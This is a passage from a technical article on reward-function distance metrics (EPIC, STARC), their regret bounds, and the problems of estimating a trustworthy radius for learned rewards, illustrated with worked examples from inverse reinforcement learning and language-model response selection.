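- ‖R₁‖ is the size of the true reward.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all time steps, which is 10 if γ = 0.9.
- K is the coverage constant. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it.

The proof starts from two normalised rewards that differ by δ on average over the coverage distribution. For either optimal policy, the average difference is then at most Kδ per step, or Kδ/(1 − γ) in total. The loss involves two such differences, which gives a factor of 2. Another factor of 2 arises because the EPIC distance is half the distance between the normalised rewards. The last factor, 4, comes from undoing the normalisation. EPIC's canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none larger than ‖R₁‖, so it can be up to four times as large as the original.

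‖R₁‖ is the root mean square of the rewards over the coverage distribution, not their Euclidean length. If a reward is +1 or −1 on each of 400 equally likely transitions, its root mean square is 1 and its Euclidean length is 20, so using the Euclidean length would make the bound 20 times looser. The proof also assumes that EPIC uses the same coverage distribution to canonicalise rewards.

### How small the distance must be

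Take a task with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. It has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 conceivable transitions, and a uniform coverage distribution gives each a probability of 1/400. K is then at most 400. It is exactly 400 if the starting state and the outcomes of actions are certain, because a deterministic policy then makes its first transition with probability 1. The bound becomes

16 × 400 × 10 × ‖R₁‖ × D = 64,000 · ‖R₁‖ · D

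If every reward is +1 or −1, then ‖R₁‖ = 1 and all returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The bound drops below 20 only when D is less than 0.00031, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999998. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of that range, D would have to be ten times smaller.

The bound is more informative for some other rewards. If only two transitions have a reward, one positive and one negative of the same size, the range of returns can be 283 times the root mean square. Even then, the bound is uninformative unless D is below 0.0044. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the two good learned rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07. The task was different, but these figures give an idea of the distances that successful reward learning achieves.

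A narrower coverage distribution can reduce K. The bound is tightest when the distribution resembles the transitions the two optimal policies make, but finding those policies requires the training that a reward distance is meant to avoid. If the distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no finite K exists.

Continuous tasks need a different theorem because an optimal policy may follow a single path that has probability zero under a continuous coverage distribution. The reward along that path could then change arbitrarily without affecting the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz, meaning they change at a limited rate between neighbouring transitions. Their bound adds a term for how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution. Regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided the coverage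 distribution's density stays above some positive minimum everywhere.

EPIC may have little connection to performance at the distances that occur in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods that revise a reward over several rounds, and measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and a reference reward. If rewards closer to the reference trained better policies, distance and benchmark score should have had a clearly negative correlation. The rank correlation was −0.08 on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the loss when the distance is tiny but allows a distant reward to train a good policy. The study also measured distance on the transitions of a competent policy, so there may be no finite K for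 policies that behave differently.

### Why EPIC does not bound normalised regret

Yu and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that EPIC distance bounds the difference in performance between the two policies. This holds for a loss measured in units of reward, but EPIC gives no bound on normalised regret, because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary and a loss of 0.1 could be negligible or the largest possible.

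The reason is that EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution. Recall the robot that moves between a hall and a kitchen on a slippery floor, where a move succeeds 80% of the time. Let X be the kitchen reward, which pays 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Let Z pay 2 when a move from the hall fails and −0.5 when it succeeds. The average of Z for that move is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so Z has no effect on the return of any policy. Now compare

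R₁ = Z + εX and R₂ = Z − εX

for a small positive ε. Under R₁ the robot should go to the kitchen and stay there, and under R₂ it should never leave the hall. The two rewards order all policies in opposite ways, so optimising one gives the worst possible policy for the other. But both rewards consist mostly of Z, and the smaller ε is, the more similar they look to EPIC:

| ε | EPIC distance | Range of true returns | Normalised regret |
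|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.76 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 1 |

EPIC's theorem still holds here. With ε = 0.01, K is 8 and ‖R₁‖ is 0.73, so the bound on the loss is about 4.7. The actual loss is only 0.098, but that is the largest loss possible in this example. Z contributes to ‖R₁‖ but not to the range of returns, so the ratio of ‖R₁‖ to that range can grow without limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same construction works in every environment, and against every distance that normalises rewards after removing shaping but not S′-redistribution.

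They argue that the range of returns is the right yardstick because it measures how much there is to gain or lose. This is convincing for a fixed environment, but EPIC's yardstick has some merit if the dynamics may change. For example, if only one move in ten succeeded and ε was small, both rewards would favour slipping in the hall forever, as the slip reward does, so a small distance between them would be appropriate. The failure also requires both rewards to contain the same large redistribution term, which an unrelated error in the learned reward would not produce. However, two reward models with the same architecture and starting weights could plausibly share such a term if they give similar arbitrary values to transitions that never occur.

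### STARC's two theorems

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

They call it *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

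Completeness also requires the distance between any two trivial rewards to be zero. U and L may depend on the environment and the distance function, but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

For the radius of a ball of plausible rewards to bound regret, the distance must be sound. If the true reward lies within a distance r of the learned one, soundness guarantees that any change of policy the learned reward favours loses at most U·r of the range of true returns. Unlike EPIC's original theorem, this bound covers any two policies, so it also applies when training stops early or never finds the optimum. Completeness rules out needlessly strict distances, because a large distance then implies that some change of policy the learned reward favours would substantially lower the true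 return.

### Why STARC distances are sound

The proof begins with the two standardised rewards, after canonicalisation and normalisation. If they differ by at most δ on every transition, any policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). A STARC distance d may use a norm other than the largest difference, but all norms on a finite list of numbers are within constant factors of each other. So there is a constant k such that any policy's two standardised returns differ by at most k·d.

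Suppose the learned return of π₂ is at least as high as that of π₁. The true return of π₁ is at most k·d above its learned return, and the true return of π₂ is at most k·d below its own. Moving from π₁ to π₂ therefore loses at most 2k·d of true return.

This loss is still in standardised units. Multiplying it by the size of the canonical true reward converts it back. Skalse and colleagues show that the range of returns is a norm on canonical rewards, because it is zero only for the zero reward. The size of the canonical reward is therefore at most a constant times the range of returns, and multiplying the constants gives U. This step fails for EPIC because its canonical rewards include ones like Z, which have a positive size although every policy earns the same return.

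### Why STARC distances are complete

The proof of completeness uses the geometry of occupancy measures, which together form a solid. Each reward gives a direction across this solid, and the first step is to prove that the angle θ between the two directions is at least a constant times d. Because the solid has an interior, a small sphere fits inside it. A plane that contains both directions and passes through the sphere's centre cuts the sphere in a circle. One pair of opposite points on this circle has the same learned return, and each point corresponds to a policy. The true returns of these two policies differ by the diameter of the sphere, times the length of the true reward along the solid, times sin θ. Since sin θ is at least 2θ/π for angles up to 90°, the loss is at least a constant times d.

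L depends directly on the diameter of the sphere, which may be very small. When a model gives one of n responses to a single prompt, the largest sphere that fits among its possible policies has a diameter of 0.82 for n = 3 and 0.0002 for n = 10,000. This proof therefore gives a very weak lower bound in large tasks.

L also depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, and rewards depend only on states, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

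### Uniqueness, and what it leaves open

If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then for any two rewards with a non-trivial true reward

L₁ · d₁ ≤ worst normalised regret ≤ U₂ · d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument works with the distances swapped. Each distance is thus within constant factors of the other, a relation that mathematicians call bilipschitz equivalence. Every sound and complete distance is equivalent in this sense to every STARC distance.

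Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly. They are right about which rewards count as identical and about how regret shrinks as the distance goes to zero. But their result doesn't limit the constants, so U may be large, U and L may be far apart, and two STARC distances may assign very different numbers to the same pair of rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses one STARC distance as its standard and calls the choice "not very consequential", because all of them are bilipschitz equivalent. That is reasonable for the paper's own theorems, which mostly concern whether a distance is zero or can become small. But for a developer who has to pick a numerical radius, the choice can determine whether the bound is informative.

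### Three responses

The standard distance in that paper is half the Euclidean distance between the normalised canonical rewards, which equals sin(θ/2) when the angle between them is θ. For a single prompt with equally weighted responses, the canonical reward is the reward minus its average.

In the example about the dose of a drug, the learned reward gives 1, 0 and −1 to the confident answer A, the hedged answer B and the refusal C. The true rewards within 10° of it form a ball of radius 0.087, where the correlation with the learned reward is at least 0.985. The true reward (1, 0.305, −1), apart from shifts and scaling, lies on the edge of this ball. The worst change of policy is from always giving B to giving A and C half the time each. The learned return stays at 0, while the true return falls from 0.305 to 0. True returns range from −1 to 1, so the normalised regret is 0.305/2, or about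 15%.

For three responses, the soundness proof gives U = 8/3 and a limit of 23%, so it overstates the worst case in this small example by about half.

But the 15% comes from a move between two mediocre policies, and a developer who fully optimises the learned reward would end up with "always A". On the edge of a ball with angle θ, the true reward of B can rise to √3 · tan θ while A and C stay at 1 and −1. B equals A when √3 · tan θ = 1, which happens at 30°. Up to that angle, "always A" is optimal under every reward in the ball, so full optimisation loses no true reward. At 30°, the bound on arbitrary policy changes is already 50%.

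Whether the 15% or the 0% figure applies depends on how training goes. Training that stops early can end with a mixture of responses, where the guarantee for the optimum doesn't hold. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more lenient distances.

### Ten thousand responses

With more responses, the same angle allows much more harm. Suppose a prompt has n = 10,000 equally weighted responses, and the learned reward gives +1/√n = 0.01 to half of them and −0.01 to the other half, so its Euclidean length is 1. Suppose also that the true reward differs from the learned one on only two of the good responses, where one is higher and the other lower by the same amount, and that the angle between the two rewards is 1°. Their correlation is 0.99985.

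After rescaling, the true reward assigns 1 to the other good responses, −1 to the bad ones, 2.23 to the raised response and −0.23 to the lowered one. The learned reward assigns the same value to both altered responses. Switching from always giving the raised response to always giving the lowered one lowers the true reward by 2.47 out of a range of 3.23, a normalised regret of 76%. Fully optimising the learned reward can still produce this regret, because always giving the lowered response is one of its many optimal policies.

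The ball contains worse rewards than this one. If the whole error goes into lowering the reward of one good response, switching to that response from another good one loses about 87%.

The damage is so large because the length of the learned reward is spread over 10,000 responses, while the error can all fall on one. A 1° error has a length of about 0.017, which is more than the reward of any single response. The same error spread at random over all responses would change a typical reward by only about 2%.

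A short calculation shows how the constant grows with n. Scale the canonical true reward to length 1, and split it into a part along the learned reward and a perpendicular part of length sin θ. Suppose θ is at most 90°. A change of policy that doesn't lower the learned return can then only lose true return through the perpendicular part. Two policies are never more than √2 apart, so the loss is at most √2 · sin θ. The range of n rewards with an average of 0 and a total length of 1 is at least 2/√n, which is the case where half are high and half are low. Dividing one by the other gives

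normalised regret ≤ √(n/2) · sin θ

For small angles, the error on two responses produces regret close to this limit. At 0.1° and with 10,000 responses, the regret is 11.6% and the limit is 12.3%. So the limit's growth with √n reflects how large the regret can actually get, not a weakness of the proof.

| Number of responses | Limit on the loss at 1° | Angle that guarantees a loss below 10% |
|---|---|---|
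| 10 | 3.9% | 2.6° |
| 100 | 12% | 0.81° |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.26° |
| 10,000 | none | 0.081° |

For 10,000 responses, the angle in the last column corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999999. A language model can produce far more than 10,000 responses to most prompts.

### Other weightings and norms

Weighting some responses more than others, or using a norm other than the Euclidean one, can make the constant smaller, but both changes have drawbacks.

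The distance can also weight each response, for example by how often the current model gives it. If neither of two policies gives any response more than K times its weight, the calculation above holds with K in place of n, and the limit becomes √(K/2) · sin θ. With K = 10 and an angle of 1°, the loss is at most 3.9%, however many responses exist. Equal weights with no restriction on the policies are the case K = n. The limit only covers policies that stay close to the weights, but optimisation can easily make one response more than ten times as likely, and an error on a rare response barely affects a weighted distance.

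*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that poor coverage makes regret of this kind unavoidable when a policy is learned from a fixed dataset. For any learning method, there is a true reward for which the regret is at least of order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. C is a coverage constant similar to K, and ε is the squared error of the best reward function available to the method. More data cannot remove the first term, which exists because no available function matches the true reward.

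Changing the norm can remove the dependence on n. We subtract each reward's average and divide the result by its range of returns. The distance is then the spread of the difference between the two normalized rewards, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. This is also a STARC distance. For a single prompt its constant is U = 1, because a policy change that doesn't lower the learned return can't lower the normalized true return by more than the spread. In tasks with many steps the constant is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, regardless of the number of states and actions.

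But with this norm, the two rewards in the 10,000-response example are 0.76 apart, 87 times their standard distance of 0.0087, even though both measures are STARC distances. The constant is now small, but the radius has to be large. Justifying a small radius would require evidence that the learned reward doesn't badly misjudge any response, whereas a test on a sample of responses mostly measures average error.

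A norm with a better guarantee may be worse at predicting ordinary losses. In the random environments of Skalse and colleagues, the correlation of value-adjusted levelling with regret fell from 0.856 with Euclidean norms to 0.756 when both steps used the largest entry as the norm. The rewards were also randomly generated, so errors concentrated on one or two transitions were rare. A norm that averages over errors does well in such tests, but a 1° ball under that kind of norm can contain a loss of 87%.

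## Measuring the radius

The regret bounds take the radius as given, but it is hard to measure because nobody can write down the true reward. Some researchers avoid measuring it. Liu and colleagues, for example, choose their correlation level by grid search. A developer who wants to measure it can compare the learned reward with a more trusted one, infer the distance from errors on held-out data, or work out which rewards the training data leave open.

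### Comparing with a trusted reward

Suppose that a panel of experts can judge any behaviour well but is too expensive to consult often. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying that cost once. The developer queries the expensive reward R a limited number of times and fits a proxy Rₚ that is at most ε away from it. By the triangle inequality, any learned reward R̂ then satisfies

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, Rₚ) + ε

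The developer can compute the first term on the right without consulting the experts again. This saves many expert queries in tasks with many steps, because EPIC averages over many transitions to remove shaping. Comparing five rewards on a simple control task took 17 seconds but needed nearly 17 million reward queries, far more than any panel of experts could answer.

Using the triangle inequality makes the ball larger. If the learned reward is 0.1 from the proxy and the proxy is 0.1 from the experts' reward, the radius has to be 0.2, and the guaranteed correlation drops from 0.98 to 0.92. Both distances must also use the same coverage distribution. The harder problem is that the developer still doesn't know ε, the distance from the proxy to the experts' reward, and can only estimate it from the experts' answers to a sample of queries.

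When there is no trusted reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models from different training methods, arguing that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models share an error whose variance is a quarter of the true reward's, and each also has an independent error whose variance is 1% of the true reward's. If none of these errors correlates with the true reward, the models are 0.06 apart, but each is 0.23 from the true reward. Models trained on the same human judgements could easily share such errors.

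Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two learned rewards are 0.3 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.15 or more from the true reward. So comparing models can rule out a small radius, but it can't show that the radius is small.

### The Mirage reward

Even a perfect trusted reward gives a misleading radius if the comparison covers the wrong behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called "Mirage" to defeat their own method, and tested it in their maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent, across the wall, and away from the best path to the goal.

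They measured EPIC distances from the true reward on the behaviour of a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 5% per step. The last column gives the average true return of policies trained on each reward:

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
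| fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random behaviour, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than either of the two good learned rewards. On expert behaviour, its estimated distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Only a mixture of the two behaviours shows that Mirage is a poor match, because the expert's moves often take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal.

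Gleave and colleagues conclude that a coverage distribution should be broad but plausible. This is good advice, but they trained their expert policy on the true reward, which a developer measuring the radius doesn't have. A poorly chosen distribution can also make the distances misleading. They tried four more distributions, which included physically impossible transitions and random movement inside a tiny square. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.042 on one of them and below 0.0001 on the other three. Inside the square, Mirage, the worst reward, looked almost identical to the true reward, while the reward fitted to labels, one of the best, was 0.71 away.

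On the random policy's data, the wide 95% interval for Mirage's distance was a warning. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. The interval was probably so wide because the estimate depended on how often the sample happened to include the mirage state. Expert behaviour gave no such warning, since even the upper limit was only 0.00009.

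Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test, including training a policy and watching it, predicts only what happens on the transitions it visits. But training has an advantage over passive sampling because it searches for high reward. The policies trained on Mirage had very low true returns, so scoring their behaviour with a trusted reward would have revealed the problem.

One policy that performs well isn't enough, however. The experiment's other two learned rewards were inferred from demonstrations by an algorithm that trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the returns from training on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did far worse, probably because they reached transitions that the original policies had avoided.

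A developer should therefore measure the distance on a mixture of ordinary behaviour and behaviour from several policies optimised for the learned reward, and repeat the measurement whenever that reward changes. This catches errors that optimisation has already found, but a stronger optimiser may find others.

### Noise in the estimate

Even with good coverage, estimation error can distort the radius. In the robot-arm test of STARC, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90. This is 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale of the Pearson distance, which corresponds to an angle of 53°.

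Skalse and colleagues suggest that errors can't cancel because the calculation adds up absolute values. This would explain why the estimate was too high, but not why the estimate for the negated reward was too low, at 1.71 instead of 2. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, because it pulls the rewards' correlation towards zero and their distance towards √2, or about 1.41. The two estimates correspond to correlations of 0.60 instead of 1 and −0.46 instead of −1. A randomly generated reward, which should be nearly uncorrelated with the true one, had an estimated distance of 1.38.

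Noise of this kind makes small distances too large. Overestimating the radius is safer than underestimating it, but the resulting ball is too big to be useful. A developer can check for this noise by estimating the distance between the learned reward and a shaped copy of it. The true distance is zero, so any positive estimate is error. The first row of the maze table is a similar check, and the noise was negligible there.

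Human ratings cause the same problem. Suppose two people's ratings of the same responses have a correlation of 0.5 and differ only through random noise. Even a perfect reward model would have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with one person's ratings, and would appear to be 0.38 away from the truth. Averaging ten ratings per response reduces this distance to 0.15. Dividing the measured correlation by its highest possible value corrects for the noise, but the correction is uncertain, and even small errors in it matter when the radius is small.

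### From held-out error to a radius

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on data they kept out of training. If the data contain numerical scores, the model's error can be converted to a distance. Once both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the test data, their mean squared difference is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². The Pearson distance D is therefore half the root-mean-square error, so an error of 0.2 standard deviations gives a radius of 0.1.

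Estimating the radius from pairwise comparisons requires an extra assumption. If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the angle between them is 180° times the share of random pairs that they order differently. A reward model that gets 10% of pairs wrong is then 18° from the true reward, a distance of 0.16. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally weighted responses, guaranteeing a loss below 10% required an angle of at most 0.081°, so the model would have to get at most about one pair in 2,200 wrong.

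Either way, the result holds only for responses like those in the test set. Skalse and colleagues reject test-set accuracy as a measure of reward quality because optimising the reward changes how the agent behaves.

### A response with a probability of one in a million

Suppose that a language model gives a certain response to a prompt with a probability of one in a million. In standard deviations, its learned reward is 100 and its true reward is −1. On all other responses the two rewards agree exactly, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance under the model's own distribution is then easy to work out:

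- The variance of the learned reward is about 1 + 10⁻⁶ × 100² = 1.01, and that of the true reward is 1.
- The covariance is about 1 + 10⁻⁶ × 100 × (−1) = 0.9999.
- The correlation is 0.9999/√1.01 = 0.995.
- The Pearson distance is √((1 − 0.995)/2) = 0.05.

This is less than the distance of the successful preference-based reward in the maze. But if the model has about a million possible responses with roughly normal rewards, the best of the others scores about 4.9, so full optimisation always selects the response that scores 100. That choice loses about 60% of the range of true returns compared with the best response. If the selected response had a true reward of −100 instead of −1, the distance would still be only 0.10.

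Pairwise accuracy is even less informative here. Fewer than two random pairs in a million are in the wrong order, so the formula for normally distributed rewards gives a distance of about 0.000003, almost 20,000 times too small. A test on 10,000 random responses would miss the bad one 99% of the time, and a test would need about three million responses to have a 95% chance of including it.

A single sample from the optimised policy would reveal the error. If half the test responses come from the original model and half from the optimised one, the distance rises from 0.05 to 0.88, much as it does for Mirage under the mixture of policies.

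### When low error guarantees low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) calls this situation an error-regret mismatch. The paper proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret if the data distribution gives every state and action a positive probability. But for any fixed level of error, a reward with that error can still lead to high regret under some realistic data distributions.

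A short calculation for a single prompt shows both results. Let ε be the average absolute error on the data, as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and let m be the probability of the least likely response. Each response's error contributes at least m times its size to the average, so the errors on all responses add up to at most ε/m. A policy change that doesn't lower the learned return therefore lowers the true return by at most ε/m of the range. If m is one in a million, guaranteeing a loss below 10% of the range requires an average error below one ten-millionth of the range.

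Conversely, suppose some very bad response has a probability below ε. A learned reward could be correct on every other response and rate this one just above the best. Its average error would be below ε, but optimisation would select the bad response. If there are more than 1/ε bad responses, no choice of data can prevent this, because they can't all have a probability of ε or more. With an error of 1% of the range, 101 bad responses are enough. In tasks with many steps, this can also happen if the state-action pairs that a bad policy visits have a total probability below ε.

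Between these extremes, regret depends on how far the policy moves from the data. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines the error of a reward model as its expected squared error, ε², on responses from a base policy. It proves lower bounds on regret to show that coverage is necessary, although it notes that squared error may not be the tightest measure. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an upper limit. For any policy π, the learned and true returns differ by at most

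√(C · ε²)

where C is the average, over responses drawn from π, of how many times more likely π makes them than the base policy does. In the one-in-a-million example, ε² is 10⁻⁶ × 101² = 0.0102. A policy that always gives the bad response has C = 1,000,000, and the limit is 101, which is exactly its error. For a policy with C = 10, the limit is only 0.32.

So a stated radius is incomplete without a limit on how far the policy may move. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also treats the two as separate requirements. It examines in what sense the reward model is close to the true reward, and in what sense the reference policy is a good proxy for the "comparator", the high-reward policy against which it measures regret.

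### What regularisation changes

Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, limits this movement automatically. With N = 100, the bad response appears among the samples 0.01% of the time, and with N = 10,000, about 1% of the time. Reaching 50% takes almost 700,000 samples.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, so developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(learned reward/β) and then rescales all of them to add up to 1. Assuming normal rewards for the other responses, the example works out as follows:

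| β | Probability of the bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.015% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| 7 | 61% | −0.56 |
| 5 | 99.8% | −1.00 |

A strong penalty keeps the bad response rare, but it also prevents almost all improvement. With a weaker penalty, the policy changes abruptly. Making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain adds only ln(1,000,000), or about 14 units, of divergence. At β = 5 the penalty is about 70, less than the learned reward of 100. Fluri and colleagues show that error-regret mismatch can persist under regularisation in general.

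Capping the learned reward makes the penalty much more effective. If the developer caps it at 5 standard deviations and uses β = 0.5, the policy gives the bad response only 0.3% of the time, and the average true reward rises to about 2.0. The cap also reduces the measured distance from 0.05 to 0.003, but optimisation without a penalty would still select the bad response, because its capped reward of 5 is higher than 4.9. A regularised policy is safe if errors are small relative to β and to the rarity of the responses they affect, which one can't determine from an average distance.

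### What the data can identify

A developer can also derive a radius without testing the learned reward, by considering the set of all rewards that would have produced the same training data, even with an unlimited amount of it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures this ambiguity by the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two rewards in it. If the developer's model of how the data are generated is right, the set contains both the learned and the true reward, so its diameter is a valid radius. This radius may be up to twice as large as necessary, because the learned reward could lie in the middle of the set.

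The diameter depends on how people reveal their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, often by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they sometimes make mistakes but make large ones less often than small ones. Under this assumption, the diameter is zero for every STARC distance. The same is true for comparisons of responses to one prompt if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the preference probabilities determine the difference in reward between any two responses.

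A person who always acts optimally reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes makes mistakes, because mistakes show how much worse the other options are. Suppose an expert always chooses the hedged answer B in the drug-dose example. The confident answer A might be almost as good and the refusal C far worse, with rewards close to (1, 1, −2), or the reverse, with rewards close to (−2, 1, 1). These two possibilities are almost 120° apart, a distance of 0.87. A ball that large gives no useful bound on arbitrary changes of policy, even though full optimisation would select B under either reward.

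These results assume that the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a wide class of models of human behaviour, the diameter becomes 1, the largest possible value, if the transition probabilities differ at all from those in training. Changing the discount factor also makes the diameter 1, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next.

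The robot on the slippery floor shows how much a tiny change can matter. The reward term Z pays 2 when a move from the hall fails and −0.5 when it succeeds. It averages zero if 80% of moves succeed, so we can't tell from behaviour on that floor whether the true reward contains +1,000 Z or −1,000 Z. If the success rate falls to 79%, Z averages 0.025, and the two candidates differ by 50 for every attempted move. One now rewards trying to leave the hall as often as possible, and the other rewards never trying.

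*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives an example that doesn't need such large rewards. On a slippery grid, a step to the right may drift diagonally. Two reward functions are equal on average there, and both reward the agent for going right. On a grid without slipping, one still rewards going right, but the other rewards going left.

### When the model of human behaviour is wrong

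The transition probabilities and the discount factor are also part of the model that a learning algorithm uses to interpret behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if either is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The result covers the standard models of human behaviour and most other plausible ones.

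The reason is again the triangle inequality. Two rewards at distance 1 can lead to the same behaviour, so the reward the algorithm infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. The paper describes rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but in its metric that distance corresponds to an angle of 60°, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A radius of 0.5 is still far too large to be useful.

For the discount factor, the paper considers someone who can go straight to a destination or take a detour through another state. If the reward for entering the detour rises by 0.9x and the reward for the next step falls by x, the changes cancel for a person whose discount factor is 0.9, and their behaviour stays the same. If their discount factor is 0.89, the detour gains 0.01x, which is 10 when x is 1,000. Estimates of people's discount factors vary by far more than 0.01.

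These are worst cases, and they depend on the algorithm being able to infer rewards with large hidden terms. The paper discusses avoiding them by considering only plausible rewards, such as simple ones, but the true reward must then be among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

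Neither theorem matters for a language model that gives one response and receives one reward, because there are no later states and no discounting. They become relevant for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the outcome of an action depends on software or people.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also proves that even a tiny error in the observed behaviour rules out any guarantee below distance 1 if the model of behaviour is continuous, meaning that a small change in reward causes a small change in behaviour. This is because two very weak rewards with opposite signs, such as 0.01R and −0.01R, produce almost the same behaviour but are as far apart as possible.

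Human comparisons have the same weakness. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01, people prefer the better one 50.25% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and it takes about 150,000 comparisons to be reasonably sure which is better. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't help, because a large term like Z can make up most of the reward without affecting any policy's return. It would help to assume that preferences are neither extremely weak nor extremely strong after canonicalisation, but the developer would need evidence for this.

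Systematic bias is worse, because more data doesn't reduce it. If the Boltzmann model is wrong only about how consistent people are, the learned reward is just rescaled, so it still ranks policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that any other error in the model can change the ranking.

Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1, but raters are impressed by confidence and judge A as if its reward were 1.5. A reward model that learns 1.5, 1 and −1 predicts their comparisons perfectly, so held-out comparisons from the same raters show no error. The learned reward is at a distance of 0.35 from the true reward, and optimising the learned reward leads to A instead of B, a normalised regret of 50%. Detecting this problem requires a trusted source without the raters' bias.

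### What to report with a radius

A number such as Mirage's 0.017 means little without knowing how someone obtained it. A stated radius should come with:

- The exact distance function, including its canonicalisation, norm and scale.
- The coverage distribution, and how much more likely than under that distribution the optimised policy may make any response or transition.
- The estimation error, which means a confidence interval, the estimated distance between the learned reward and an equivalent copy of it, and the number of trusted judgements. If n random judgements reveal no serious error, errors with a total probability of up to about 3/n remain possible at 95% confidence.
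- The source of the trusted reward, how noisy it is, and which biases it may share with the training data. If the radius comes from identifiability instead, this means the assumed model of human behaviour and the evidence for it.

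## The worst case over all rewards within a given angle

Once a developer has a radius, soundness limits the loss from any change of policy that the learned reward favours. The developer can also look for a policy that does well under every reward in the ball. Karwowski and colleagues worked out how to do this for a ball defined by an angle. The title of their paper refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure (here, the learned reward) stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

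The ball contains every reward within an angle θ of the learned one. The angle is between the rewards' projections onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary, so this is a STARC ball, and an angle of 30° corresponds to a distance of 0.26. Every candidate is scaled to the same length as the learned reward, because otherwise the candidates with the largest magnitudes would dominate the worst case.

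### Why true return can rise and then fall

In the earlier question about the dose of a drug, the learned reward is 1 for the confident answer A, 0 for the hedged answer B and −1 for the refusal C. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, at an angle of 60° to the learned ones, and training starts from the uniform policy, which gives each response a third of the time.

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves through the solid of occupancy measures in the direction that raises learned return fastest. In the example, this means replacing C with A until C's probability reaches zero. The path then has to turn and follow the edge of the triangle, replacing B with A:

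| Probabilities of A, B and C | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

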